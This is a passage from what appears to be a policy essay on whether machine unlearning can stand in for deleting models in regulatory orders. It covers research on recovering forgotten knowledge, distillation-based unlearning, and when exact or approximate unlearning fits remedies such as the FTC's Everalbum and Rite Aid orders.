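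Further training can also bring back information that a model has supposedly forgotten. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger trained such models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest, which nobody could guess from the first group. The models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy. The extra training couldn't have taught them the answers, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

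An examiner should compare any such recovery with that of a retrained model. Gulati and Wunder gave their retrained models a routine update on 200 new records, which included none of the deleted ones. The models' error on the deleted records still moved 5 to 9 percent of the way back towards its level before deletion. Some recovery is therefore ordinary learning, and only recovery beyond that of a retrained model is evidence that the unlearning was incomplete.

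A promising response is to transfer the model's behaviour after unlearning into different weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) first trains a model to stop showing the unwanted knowledge, then trains a partly randomized copy to imitate its outputs. This gives the copy less opportunity to inherit knowledge that the first model retains but no longer shows. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the copy resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60 to 80 percent as much computation as retraining.

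The saving is modest. The copy could count as a derived model under an order worded like Rite Aid's, so a regulator that wanted to accept the method would have to say so in the order. The regulator should also test the model in the form customers will receive, after any compression, and again after major updates.

### When unlearning could replace deletion

Exact unlearning is a reasonable substitute if the company prepared for it and kept the records to prove it. If Model B's developer had kept its supplier's photos in a separate shard and discarded the model trained on it, an examiner could check the training records and repeat a sample of the training to confirm that the other models had never processed those photos. The examiner wouldn't have to rely on a membership test to find a faint trace of the photos in the weights.

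The developer would still have to delete the dropped model, along with its checkpoints and copies, so a regulator would still have to verify the deletion. Unlearning makes that problem smaller, because the developer has a lawful working model and less reason to hide the dropped one.

For a company that trained its model in the ordinary way, approximate unlearning is better suited to stopping harmful outputs than to remedying unlawful training. If a chatbot gives out somebody's phone number, a regulator can prompt it for the number in many ways, before and after the model is compressed, and order further work whenever the number appears. The regulator doesn't have to estimate ε or decide what a retrained model would have produced. Approximate unlearning is much less suitable if the company has published the weights, because others could recover the number by training the model further.

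Neither approximate nor exact unlearning is enough when an order is meant to make a company give up what it gained. With approximate unlearning, an examiner can't tell how much of the gain is still in the weights. Exact unlearning removes what the data contributed to the model, but not the company's past earnings or head start. If Everalbum had trained its models on separate shards of data, exact unlearning might have given it a lawful replacement sooner, but the FTC would still have had reason to demand the destruction of everything trained on its users' photos.
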